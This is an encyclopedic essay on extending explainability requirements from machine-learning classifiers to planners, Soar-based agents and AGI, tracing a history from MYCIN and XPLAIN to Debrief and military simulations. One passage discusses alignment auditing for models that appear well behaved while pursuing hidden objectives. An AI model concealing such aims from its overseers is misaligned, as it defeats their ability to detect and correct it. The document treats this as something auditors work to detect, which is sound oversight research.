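# Whether explainability requirements for machine learning should extend to planners, cognitive architectures and AGI

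## What it means to require an explanation from an AI system

An explainability requirement is a demand that someone be able to explain an AI system's behaviour to someone else. Laws, technical standards and engineers' design briefs all contain such demands. Explainable AI, the research field that supplies the methods, grew up largely around learned classifiers, which are trained on examples and assign one label or score to one input. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) traces this emphasis to a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, which favoured systems that make one self-contained decision at a time. Many other AI systems plan, steer robots or work for hours through a chain of actions, and it is an open question whether the same demand makes sense for them, or for an artificial general intelligence.

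*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) defines a system as explainable only with respect to some aspect of it, for some group of people, and by some means that can actually produce the explanation. The means may be the system itself, another system or a human expert. A rule that all AI should be explainable is therefore indefinite unless it specifies the aspect and the group. People also disagree about what "explainable" means. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, attribute this to the several communities that use the word, which mean different things when they ask "Why?".

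Knowing whether a system counts as AI does not help much either in deciding whether it must be explainable. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) treats explainability as a requirement on ordinary software too, and *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) extends it to hardware. If the requirement can apply to a payroll program, then a planner is not exempt merely because it learned nothing from data, nor covered merely because it counts as AI.

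### The systems in question

A learned classifier is easy to ask for an explanation because four assumptions usually hold: its input features are fixed, it gives a single output, the model does not change while in use, and the question (why this label?) is known in advance. Feature attribution methods, which give each part of the input a share of the credit for one output, depend on all four of these classifier assumptions.

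A symbolic planner is a program that searches an explicit model of actions, conditions and goals for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. People can read the model, but Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* that being symbolic is hardly enough to make a modern system explainable. Similarly, Bryson (2019) points out in *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)* that very few people can read an orchestral score and know exactly how the music will sound.

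A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of components (memories, a decision cycle, ways of learning) meant to support many tasks. The best-known are Soar and ACT-R. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), learning in both changes the knowledge the modules hold but cannot alter the modules or the connections between them. Soar keeps rules with conditions in long-term memory. On every cycle, it compares those conditions with the contents of working memory and applies the rule that matches best. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes this loop and notes its use in real robots.

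General-purpose models, today mostly large language models, can do many tasks they weren't specifically built for, including performing actions on a computer (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A model used this way is an agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions and observations. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) formalizes how an agent differs from a classifier. A classifier computes *y = f(x)*, while an agent produces a trajectory *τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)*, where *s* is the agent's internal state at each step, *a* is the action it takes and *o* is what it then observes. Success or failure is a property of the whole trajectory, not necessarily of any single step.

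Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical system at least as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adopts a similar definition after describing several others. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition, and reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. If Amodei is right, the question of whether explainability requirements should extend to AGI is partly about systems that already exist.

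### One hospital, several kinds of "why?"

Suppose a hospital uses four of these systems. One is a classifier that reads each patient's pulse, age and blood results, and it flags the patient in bed 12 as likely to deteriorate. The nurse asks why. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, argues that people who ask why nearly always mean "why this *rather than* that?" An answer to such a question is called a contrastive explanation. The nurse probably means "why bed 12 and not bed 13?", and can be answered with the readings on which the two patients differ. This explanation requires only the two patients' inputs and a model that does not change.

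The second system schedules the operating theatres. Strictly, it is a scheduler rather than a planner, since it assigns patients to rooms and days and does not string actions together, but like a planner it searches an explicit model of what is possible. Bertolucci, Dodaro and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining ASP-based Operating Room Schedules*, worked on a real tool of this sort and found that users were stuck when it returned no schedule. They extended the tool to look for a minimal set of input facts that rules a schedule out. In their sample message, the surgery planned for one specialty on day 10 exceeds the 30 hours available in operating room 5, and the three patients listed need 10, 11 and 10 hours. Methods that divide up credit for an output cannot be applied to this case, because the tool produced no schedule.

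In the third case, a robot that runs on a cognitive architecture passes the storeroom and heads for the pharmacy while fetching supplies. Miller reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that "why?" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, and ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them to roll. Both questions make sense for the robot. A rule fired because working memory held the fact that the storeroom was locked that morning (how come), and the robot went to the pharmacy to get saline (what for). The classifier's score also has a "how come", but the only purposes behind it are those of the people who installed the classifier.

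In the last example, a general-purpose agent runs the ward's logistics, ordering stock, writing to suppliers and booking porters. Real hospitals are starting more modestly. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London has begun a 15-month programme whose first tasks include matching supplier statements with invoices, according to ICT&health's *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (2026). Suppose the imagined ward runs out of infusion sets on Tuesday and the manager asks why. The cause may be an email misread on Friday, an order cancelled on Sunday, or a stock count that was wrong before the agent saw it. Nobody could have framed the question in advance, and part of explaining the shortage is finding which step to ask about. Feature attribution could show what in the input favoured the cancellation. As Baier and colleagues point out about such methods, it would not show how the action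 served the longer-term objective or how the agent expected to deal with the consequences. They add that an explanation may need to cover the sequence of decisions, the algorithm, or the environment as the agent's model represents it. If the stock count was wrong, the manager needs the last of these explained.

The question also shifts with the person asking, even when the system stays the same. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the view that a system is never opaque in itself, only opaque to someone who lacks the knowledge they need. Zednik then sorts the people around a machine-learning system by role, with a bank's loan assessor as the example. Moved to the flagged patient, the sorting looks like this:

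| Who asks | What they ask | What would count as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse entering readings (operator) | What goes in and what comes out? | The inputs, their formats and the scale of the score |
| Doctor deciding on treatment (executor) | Why does this score mean danger? | The features of the patient's condition that the score tracks |
| Patient (decision-subject) | Why me? | The facts about the patient that counted, in terms the patient can dispute |
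| Regulator (examiner) | Does the score rest on something it should not? | Evidence about the correlations the model learned |
| Developer (creator) | How does the model compute the score? | The internal variables that a repair would have to change |

Most of these people do not need to look inside the model. Zednik observes that for several roles, the useful explanation describes the features of the world that the system has picked up on. The scheme fits the logistics agent less well. The ward manager who gives it a goal is hardly an "operator" supplying inputs, since the agent gathers most of its inputs itself.

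### Cause, justification, trace, verification

People use "explanation" for at least four different things, and much of the confusion about extending the requirement comes from merging them.

An explanation may identify the cause of a system's behaviour, meaning whatever actually produced it. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) uses this sense when it proposes that an explanation should let an observer tell how far a given input influenced the output. It also lists questions that would help establish this, such as whether changing one factor would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases came out differently. Explanations of this kind are judged by their faithfulness, which is how far they reflect what really produced the behaviour. Yet the same paper also describes an explanation as the "reasons or justifications" for an outcome, which conflates what caused the outcome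 with what would justify it.

In Miller's usage, a justification gives reasons why a result is right or acceptable, whether or not those reasons played any part in producing it. Legal writers sometimes define it differently. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as a component of justification, so that one first identifies the factors behind a decision and then shows why the decision is just. This seems right for a court ruling but is too strict for an operating theatre schedule. *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling* (2018) presents a way to show users that a schedule is feasible, efficient and consistent with decisions already fixed, for instance that a nurse without a certain skill cannot take a certain job. This tells users why the schedule is good, which may be all they want to know, but not how the solver found it. An explanation can also fail to justify a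 result. If a patient's postcode raised the risk score, a faithful attribution will report that without showing that the score is right or acceptable. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point about two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP.

The two can come apart even in a system whose every rule is legible. Bertolucci and colleagues tested their tool by planting faults in solvable ten-day schedules, such as removing beds from a specialty on a certain day. The tool could respond by recommending more beds on a *different* day. That is sound advice for repairing the schedule and a wrong account of what had gone missing. (It found the sources of trouble within a minute in at least 80 per cent of runs with up to six planted faults, and in none with seven.)

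A trace is a record of the steps a system took, such as the rules it fired, the actions it chose and the tools it called. Even a complete trace can fail to explain the system's behaviour. Čyras and colleagues note that the earliest expert systems could show which inference rules led to a decision but conveyed little about the system's general goals or strategy. A language model's trace also includes text the model generates to describe its own reasoning. Chaduvula and colleagues call such traces "necessary but insufficient" because this description can differ from what drove the behaviour, and they recommend checking each stated intention against the log of what the agent then did.

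Verification means checking that a result meets stated conditions, which does not require understanding how the result was found. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) illustrates this with a maze. A person who is told only that a path exists must solve the maze to check the claim. If shown the path, they can check it at a glance without learning how it was found. A list of the features that mattered to the system would explain its process but would not help with checking. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) also treats knowing why a system produced an output and verifying the output as separate problems, and cautions that even a provably correct output can be extremely difficult to prove correct. Great Ormond Street's plan to run its agents alongside the existing manual processes is verification in this sense, because staff can compare the two sets of results without considering the agents'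 reasons.

### What people want explanations for

Čyras and colleagues suggest that anyone asking for an explanation should first decide what they will do with it, since understanding is seldom the only goal.

*Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) treats explanation as what gives people the information they need to use a complaint or appeal procedure. A patient who wants to contest a decision therefore needs an explanation that identifies something they can challenge and someone they can take the challenge to. An engineer debugging the system needs to know which step failed, in detail that would be useless to the patient. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) holds that whether an explanation is suitable depends on the audience and the context.

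Bad explanations are worst at calibrating trust, which means relying on a system only as much as it deserves. Miller notes that an explainer may want to persuade while the listener wants to understand, and even allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better for getting people to act. That would be a defect for a nurse deciding whether to believe an alarm, because an explanation that raises confidence equally in right and wrong alarms doesn't help the nurse tell them apart.

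Bryson argues that the explanation needed to assign responsibility is about people: who built, tested, sold and ran the system, and what records they kept. An auditor examining a bank asks for its accounts, not a map of its employees' synapses. The argument is persuasive about liability, and it applies to the planner and the logistics agent as much as to the classifier.

It is weaker for the remaining purpose, detecting bad aims. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes alignment auditing, which investigates whether a model that seems well behaved is pursuing hidden objectives, and distinguishes finding out *whether* a model has such an objective from finding out *what* it is. An auditor of aims needs to know how a model might behave in future, but financial accounts show only where the money went, not what an employee with a clean record would do with the keys to the vault. This purpose hardly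 arises for the ward's classifier, which has no aims, and anyone can inspect the theatre scheduler's objective because it is written in its model. A general-purpose model's aims, if it has any, emerged in training, and nobody wrote them down. For an AGI of that kind, detecting bad aims would be the most important purpose.

### Extending the duty, the method or the test

To "extend" an explainability requirement from classifiers to other systems can mean three different things.

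Extending explainability requirements to planners and agents can mean that somebody must explain these systems too, though not necessarily the system itself. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explainable system so that the explaining system and the explained system may be distinct, and reserves "self-explainable" for cases where they are the same. A hospital could meet a duty to explain its logistics agent through separate software or a member of staff.

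Extending the method is a technical proposal to apply techniques that work on classifiers, especially feature attribution, to the new system. The techniques can fail there even though the duty to explain still applies, as with the theatre scheduler that returns no schedule. The duty then has to be met with other tools, which may not exist.

Leue and colleagues include the test of a good explanation in their definition of "explanation". It must be correct, in the sense that one can deduce it from provably correct models of the system and its context, and it must measurably improve somebody's understanding. This standard is demanding but intelligible for software that engineers specify from the ground up, such as their example of a traffic management system. Nobody has a provably correct model of a large language model's behaviour, so on this definition nothing anyone said about the logistics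 agent's reasoning would count as an explanation. A test developed for classifiers is too lenient, because attributions could be faithful for each of the agent's actions and the manager would still not know why the ward ran out of infusion sets.

People who seem to disagree about extending explainability requirements sometimes have different requirements in mind. Bryson sees no use in "deep explanation", an account of what every weight in a neural network does, and would let vendors decide how much of a system's inner workings to reveal. Yet Bryson would require records of the human decisions behind all commercial AI systems, including planners and agents. This broad requirement does not draw on the explanation methods that researchers devised for classifiers.

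## 1975 to 1993: Expert systems and the first explanation requirements

Expert systems were the first AI programs required to explain their output. They apply the knowledge of human specialists, usually written as if-then rules, to problems in the specialists' field. The best known is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. MYCIN's designers set the requirement because they thought doctors would be more likely to accept a program's advice if the program could explain it.

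MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of the designers, added a command that displayed the LISP code for the rule behind the program's current question. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the group's later account, describes how its members realized that the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a doctor. In 1973 G. A. Gorry of MIT made a stronger demand. Gorry's group had a program that made good decisions about acute kidney failure, but Gorry argued that experts could use and improve such a program only if it gave its reasons in terms a physician could understand, so that they could find and correct a faulty step. By 1975 explanation was a major topic of the Stanford group's papers. The group eventually listed five reasons for wanting it: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Persuasion mattered because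 doctors are morally and legally responsible for what they do with a program's advice.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN reasoned backwards. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that could conclude something about the organism's identity, and any unknown condition in one of those rules became a new goal. Some facts it could get only by asking the doctor. It recorded every goal, the rules it had tried and whether they had succeeded in what the designers called a history tree. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation that involved these goals:

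| Goal | How MYCIN pursued it |
|---|---|
| Identity of the organism | Rule 003, which uses the organism's category |
| Category of the organism | Rule 037, which uses the three facts below and the organism's shape |
| Whether it needs oxygen | Rule 027 |
| Gram stain (a laboratory dye test) | The doctor's answer to question 11 |
| Whether the patient caught the infection in hospital | Question 15, not yet answered |

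In one consultation, a doctor typed WHY instead of answering MYCIN's question 15. MYCIN printed the rule that needed the answer, rule 037, and the goal that rule served, which was to determine the organism's category. The printout separated the conditions already met (the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen) from the one still open, that the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. If that condition also held, there was "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The .8 is a certainty factor, MYCIN's measure of support for a conclusion. A second WHY moved the explanation one goal up the tree, showing that rule 003 used the category to identify the organism.

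The HOW command moved down the tree instead. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established the organism's oxygen needs, it cited rule 027, which had assigned a certainty of .8 that the organism could grow with or without oxygen and .2 that it could not tolerate oxygen. When asked about the Gram stain, MYCIN replied that the doctor had supplied it in answer to question 11.

After a consultation, the doctor could also ask why MYCIN had ruled something out. In one example, the program was asked about streptococcus. It searched for rules that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, found only rule 033, and reported that one of the rule's conditions, that the organism was spherical, was already known to be false. This was a contrastive explanation, some forty years before Miller's survey. MYCIN could give it because the designers had built every rule from about 60 standard components,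 each with an English template, and had written a separate routine for each type of question they expected.

### What physicians asked for

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians to test whether doctors wanted this. Eighty-five had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors who received the questionnaire. The physicians rated 15 statements about what a consultation system should be able to do, on a scale from −2 to +2.

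A system's ability to explain its decisions ranked first, with an average of 1.42, ahead of being portable and flexible (1.14). Never making an error in treatment planning ranked thirteenth (−0.25), and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked fourteenth (−0.45).

The survey did not measure whether doctors cared more about explanation than accuracy. Both statements about accuracy required perfection, which a doctor could reject as unreasonable while still caring a great deal about the error rate. Doctors also never had to choose between an accurate system that could not explain itself and a less accurate one that could. Teach and Shortliffe write that physicians will reject dogmatic advice even from a system with impressive diagnostic accuracy, but the ratings do not establish this. They are more careful in their recommendation, where they write that doctors will accept a system that performs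 as well as a human expert, provided it can also explain itself and seems reasonable to work with.

The evidence that doctors wanted explanations seems fairly strong. Academic and private doctors made much the same demands of computers, even though they disagreed about how computers would affect medicine. But 46 per cent of the sample had no computing experience, which means many were rating a kind of system they had never used.

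### Rules without reasons

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, found their limits when he tried to teach with them. The tutoring program GUIDON used MYCIN's rules to instruct medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, reports Clancey's surprise at how little the explanation facility could do for a student. The trace correctly displayed the rules the program had used, but those rules left out much of what the people who wrote them had been thinking.

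MYCIN's rules lacked, among other things, the medical reasons behind them, which Clancey calls support knowledge. One rule forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. The rule includes neither fact, and MYCIN could give correct advice without them. A doctor needs them to know when to break the rule, for example when the infection might kill the child and discoloured teeth would be the lesser harm.

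The rules also did not state MYCIN's strategy, which was the order in which it pursued goals and asked questions. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 before checking whether the patient is an alcoholic. This avoids asking the doctor whether a small child is an alcoholic, but the trace prints the two conditions as if they served the same purpose. Elsewhere the order had no purpose, because MYCIN tried competing rules in numerical order, which was the order in which the developers had entered them. MYCIN therefore often asked one question before another only because a developer had entered its rule first. That explains the order accurately, but a student who took it for medical strategy would learn something false.

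Human experts are also an imperfect standard for explanation. Clancey found that doctors often could not say why the rules they followed were correct. When they did offer reasons, they did so slowly and tentatively, and Clancey doubted that they had ever consciously gone through those steps. A false justification can still be useful. Medical students were taught that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biological research has since discredited that explanation, but the rule still holds.

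Sometimes more general ideas explain a rule better than more detail does. Under one MYCIN rule, a low white blood cell count points to three particular bacteria. Clancey explains that a low count is a form of weakened immunity, which leaves a patient vulnerable to organisms that normally live in the body, including these three. Clancey also describes a program that similarly related each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis to a standard sequence in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms.

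Clancey and colleagues then reorganized MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept strategy separate from medical knowledge. Under one of its strategic rules, the program pursues any unusual causes of a disease, and a separate classification of diseases records which causes are unusual. Unraveling the original rules took many hours with the people who had written them. The reorganization also made explanation harder in one respect. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* points out that translating NEOMYCIN's general strategic rules into English did not produce useful explanations, because a doctor wants to know what the strategy means for a particular patient. Some of the strategy also remained implicit in the order of the strategic rules.

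### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a program

William Swartout, then at MIT, worked on a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to use the program and say aloud any questions they had. They asked about its methods, the justification for its actions, and its vocabulary. One user did not know how to answer when the program asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable, because the function was abnormal but not changing.

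The old program could explain its methods by translating its own code into English, but it justified them badly. When a user asked why it needed the patient's calcium level, it answered that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This was accurate but didn't tell the doctor what calcium had to do with digitalis. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing why the baking powder is there. The programmers had used the missing reasons to write the program but left them out because it could run without them.

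Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the program and keep a record of how it did so. His system, XPLAIN, starts from two bodies of knowledge. The domain model contains medical facts. For example, low potassium, high calcium and too much digitalis each increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous rhythm. The domain principles contain general methods. One method for anticipating a drug's toxicity is to look for any finding that causes the same dangerous change as the drug, and to reduce the dose if the patient has that finding.

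XPLAIN matches this principle against the facts. Low potassium fits, and so does high calcium, so XPLAIN writes one dose-reducing step for each and saves the match. Later, when the finished program asks for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", XPLAIN can use the saved material. Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, shows where each part of the answer comes from:

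1. The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity. (This is the goal above the current step.)
2. Low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and digitalis increases automaticity too. (These are the facts that matched the principle.)
3. So if potassium is low, the system reduces the dose. (This is the principle's method, with potassium filled in.)

If the doctor then asks why the program wants the calcium level, the answer is shorter and points out the similarity to potassium.

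XPLAIN's explanations are also based on a trace, but of how the program was written rather than how it ran, as in MYCIN. The reasons XPLAIN gives for a step justify the step and are also the actual reason it is in the program. This makes the explanations unusually strong, but it depends on keeping the record from the start. Swartout considered having software work out the principles behind a finished program instead, but concluded that it would need as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN and might find more than one rationale that fitted the same code.

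Writing down the reasons also exposed a mistake in the old program, which treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis. This did not fit the principle, so Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the kidneys' removal of the drug. The program should have been adjusting a different calculation.

XPLAIN's justifications were incomplete, however. In one example, the new program multiplies the dose by 0.8 when the patient's calcium is too high (the old program used 0.75). XPLAIN obtained such constants by prompting the developer, so it could explain why the dose should fall but not why it should fall by a fifth.

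### Criteria for a good explanation facility

Swartout continued this work with Cécile Paris and Johanna Moore, with money from DARPA, which later funded explainable AI. Their paper *Explanations in knowledge systems* describes a framework that recorded general problem-solving strategies and the meanings of terms as well as justifications. The user who was unsure about "stable" needed the meaning of the term.

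In 1993 Swartout and Moore set out five criteria for judging an explanation facility:

- **Fidelity:** the explanation accurately represents what the system does.
- **Understandability:** its users can follow it.
- **Sufficiency:** the system contains enough knowledge to answer the questions users have.
- **Low construction overhead:** providing explanations does not add much work for the developers, or saves them work elsewhere.
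- **Efficiency:** explaining does not slow the system down much.

Fidelity, understandability and efficiency apply however developers built the system. One can ask whether an explanation of a neural network is accurate, whether a nurse can follow it and how long it takes to compute. Sufficiency and low construction overhead, as Swartout and Moore meant them, apply only when developers write down the system's knowledge and can choose to write down more. Sufficiency could apply to other systems if it meant only that the answers must be available somewhere, but there may then be no way to meet it.

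Even the fidelity criterion was easier to meet in expert systems than it might seem. MYCIN printed the same rules that it ran, so its explanations could hardly differ from its behaviour. Core, Lane and colleagues (2006) did not have this advantage in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, because they were adding explanations to military simulation characters that other people had already built. Soar controlled some of these characters. In their example, soldiers throw a grenade into a room before entering. If the simulation stores this as a fixed sequence of steps, it does not record why they throw the grenade. An expert can write the reason in by hand, but if a programmer later changes the behaviour and does not update the explanation, the explanation becomes false.

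### Is symbolic AI transparent by nature?

People often say that symbolic AI is transparent and that opacity arrived with machine learning, and this is partly true. Clancey could work out what MYCIN's rules left out because he could read them, and he credits the explicit recording of medical knowledge with making it possible to examine and improve that knowledge. A symbolic system can also easily produce a faithful trace.

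But a person can read a rule and still misunderstand it. A doctor who saw that steroid treatment was evidence for *E. coli* meningitis, with a certainty factor of .4, would naturally take the number as the strength of the evidence. Clancey found that the number in such rules generally mixed probability with a judgement of costs and benefits, including how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing treatment. The rule does not show how much of the .4 comes from each. Clancey also remarks that designers chose rules because they seemed clear and modular, yet the uniform format concealed the conditions' different functions.

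Later symbolic systems can be even harder to explain. In answer set programming and constraint programming, people state the conditions a solution must meet, and a general solver looks for one. Čyras and colleagues say these techniques are effectively interpretable but their workings are difficult to explain. The operating theatre scheduler is a system of this type, and its users could have read all its rules without learning why it returned no schedule.

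## 1994 to 2026: Agents built on cognitive architectures

A doctor who typed WHY during a MYCIN consultation got one rule in reply. An agent built on a cognitive architecture is harder to question, because it acts continuously and any one action can depend on perception, several memories and many rules. Some of these agents also learn, so the knowledge behind an action may have changed by the time somebody asks about it.

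### How Soar decides

Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that Soar fires every rule whose conditions match and chooses only between operators, which are actions such as driving forward or searching memory. Summaries of Soar often describe it less exactly, as applying the best-matching rule on each cycle.

Suppose the hospital's supply robot runs on Soar and needs saline. Its working memory holds its goal, sensor readings and any intermediate conclusions, including that the storeroom is locked. Some rules propose operators, here going to the storeroom and going to the pharmacy. Other rules add preferences, for example that one operator is better than another or that Soar should reject one. A rule about locked rooms adds a preference to reject going to the storeroom. Once no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select going to the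 pharmacy. Further rules then carry out the operator by sending a command to the motors, and the cycle starts again with new input.

A full answer to "why the pharmacy?" must therefore include the rule that proposed it, the rule that rejected the storeroom and the procedure that weighed the preferences. An explainer could print every rule that fired, but most of them wouldn't interest a nurse.

If the preferences do not determine a choice, as when two pharmacies are open and no rule compares them, Soar reaches an impasse. Impasses also occur when no rule proposes an operator, or when Soar cannot immediately carry out the operator it has selected. Soar then creates a substate, a separate workspace where the same cycle runs to resolve the impasse. The robot might simulate going to each pharmacy, compare the distances and create a preference for the nearer one. Soar can then choose and delete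 everything in the substate except the result.

### What rule records explain and what learning hides

Soar can learn from an impasse by chunking. It traces back through the rule firings that produced the result, finds the facts outside the substate that those firings depended on, and writes a new rule with those facts as its conditions. The next time the robot is in a similar position, it chooses the nearer pharmacy at once, without simulating either trip. According to the Soar manual's chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, chunking in some real-world agents compresses hundreds of rule firings into one.

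A trace of the second trip would be accurate, but it would contain only the new rule and not the comparison of distances that justifies it, which the agent made on the first trip. This resembles Swartout's problem with the digitalis program, where the reasons lay in how a person had written the program, but here the agent wrote the rule itself while working.

If engineers switch on recording beforehand, Soar's *explain* command lets them browse the rule firings behind a learned rule one at a time. In the documentation's example, a rule for moving a robot's gripper above a block has 14 conditions and two actions and summarizes five earlier firings. For each condition, the engineer can see which earlier rule supplied the fact. According to the documentation, the newer form of chunking made it "far more difficult to understand how the learned rules were formed", and the developers wrote the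 command partly to compensate. Its output is in Soar's own notation, so it is an explanation for engineers.

The newer chunking also produces fewer, more abstract rules. An arithmetic agent learned 1,263 rules under the old version, each tied to particular digits, and learns 8 under the new one. This leaves far fewer rules to inspect, but each contains variables and inequalities instead of plain numbers.

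A learned rule can also leave out part of the reasoning it replaces. Suppose a developer marks an operator as "worst", so that the agent uses it only after everything else has failed. If that operator produces a result, classical chunking writes a rule without that condition. The rule is then an incorrect summary of why the agent acted, and the agent may apply it as a first resort. Current versions can also trace the preferences behind a choice, which is meant to prevent this.

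Soar also learns by reinforcement, attaching a number to an operator in a given situation and adjusting it after each reward. If the robot drives fast towards an object, the cause may be that "fast" has the higher number, which sums up earlier trips without showing which of them mattered. Laird notes that agents can combine these numbers with ordinary rules, such as one that always avoids collisions, and that Soar uses the numbers only when other preferences leave the choice open. This limits how much behaviour depends on them.

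An agent with episodic memory stores a snapshot after every decision and can step backwards through them to look for what influenced the present situation. But the snapshots cover only the top-level state, so they omit the deliberation inside a substate.

### Debrief: explaining a decision by replaying it

The first well-known attempt to make Soar agents explain themselves avoided rule traces. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, shares the expert-system researchers' objections to them. Johnson's program, Debrief, worked with TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot. In the example, the fighter is on patrol when an unknown aircraft appears on radar. A friendly surveillance plane confirms that it is hostile, and the fighter shoots it down. Afterwards a user selects the statement "I started using my weapons" and asks for the reason. Debrief works out the answer in five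 steps:

1. **Record.** During the mission, Debrief stores the details that changed each time the agent applied an operator that developers had marked as worth explaining. This takes several hundred stored items per mission, compared with more than 6,000 rule firings.
2. **Recall.** It rebuilds the situation at the moment of the decision, when the agent had just chosen its path towards the other aircraft.
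3. **Replay.** It disconnects a copy of that situation from the sensors and controls and lets TacAir-Soar decide again. If the agent does not choose its weapons this time, Debrief has rebuilt the wrong moment and tries a slightly earlier state.
4. **Change.** It removes one detail and replays the decision. If the agent now does something else, the detail mattered. When the detail is an object with properties of its own, Debrief removes those one by one too. In this case it needed seven replays, two to establish that the other aircraft mattered and five to find out which facts about it did.
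5. **Report.** It lists the details that mattered, along with an action the agent might have taken had things been slightly different, which was to fly closer first.

The decision depended partly on the aircraft being the primary threat and on the rules of engagement allowing the fighter to fire. The user could then ask why the agent believed it was allowed to fire. Debrief answered that the aircraft was hostile, that the fighter had identified it electronically and that the surveillance plane had confirmed the identification.

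Debrief had to experiment because Soar does not let an agent read its own rules. Soar's designers chose this restriction to reflect how poorly people can introspect on their own memory. LIME later used a similar method on classifiers, varying the input and observing the output. But Debrief varied the agent's internal beliefs and intermediate decisions, which a classifier does not have, so it could explain an action by an earlier assessment and then explain the assessment.

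This is good evidence about causes, because Debrief tests the same program that made the decision. But Johnson reports that when the reason for a decision is the absence of something, Debrief may miss it unless the developers represent the absence explicitly. Removing one detail at a time also fails when either of two details would have been enough, since removing one changes nothing. The replay also uses the agent's present rules, so if the agent has learned since the mission, Debrief may be explaining what the agent would do today.

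Johnson tried Debrief's explanations on US Naval Reserve fighter pilots and reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the agent's performance and building confidence in it, but gives no figures. The pilots often wanted to challenge statements in them, which is why Debrief came to explain beliefs as well as actions.

### Simulated soldiers and the term "explainable AI"

The term "explainable artificial intelligence" comes from work on Full Spectrum Command, a training game that puts a US Army captain in charge of about 120 simulated soldiers in urban combat. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes how players could feel that their orders had little effect on the soldiers, or blame the AI for their own mistakes. Core and colleagues, who include van Lent, credit this work with coining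 the term.

The first system to carry the name ran on game AI that commercial developers had built as a hierarchy of tasks, not on a learned classifier or a cognitive architecture. An order to clear a building split into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building, the assault split into floors, and so on down to the movements of single soldiers. The explainer logged each shot and each new or changed unit or task, producing thousands or tens of thousands of records per mission. In the review after a mission, the player could click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the soldier's platoon, which covered its mission, mission status, organization, number of soldiers and remaining ammunition.

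None of the five is a "why" question. Van Lent and colleagues acknowledge that the system could not tell a captain why the platoon had to secure the perimeter first, which is the same gap as in the grenade example. They suggest generating behaviour from first principles, a remedy close to Swartout's.

Early versions also explained what squads and smaller teams were doing. The developers removed these explanations, partly to keep captains focused on platoons and partly because the explanations exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Focusing on platoons was sensible for captains, but hiding the mismatches with doctrine withheld information that an instructor would probably have wanted. The Army's evaluation of the game did not report on the explanations separately, so there is no evidence of how well they worked.

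Core and colleagues built the successor to attach to different simulations. In one of these, the trainee again played a captain and had to persuade a virtual doctor to move a clinic. Hundreds of Soar rules governed the doctor's reasoning and conversation. In their example, the captain admits that the Army is going to attack, and the doctor ends the discussion. A student reviewing the conversation can ask the doctor why the negotiation failed, and the doctor replies that he no longer trusted the captain. Asked why his solidarity with the captain fell, the doctor says the captain was committing to an act that the doctor did not want.

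People had to write these answers because a condition in a Soar rule may be a real precondition (a soldier needs ammunition to fire), a reason to abort or bookkeeping, and Soar does not label which. Core and colleagues linked rules to English paraphrases by hand, and in the prototype they did this only for the rules about trust. They also wrote 110 questions for this one character. Importing the separate model of physical actions, such as treating patients, was easier and exposed some bugs in the model.

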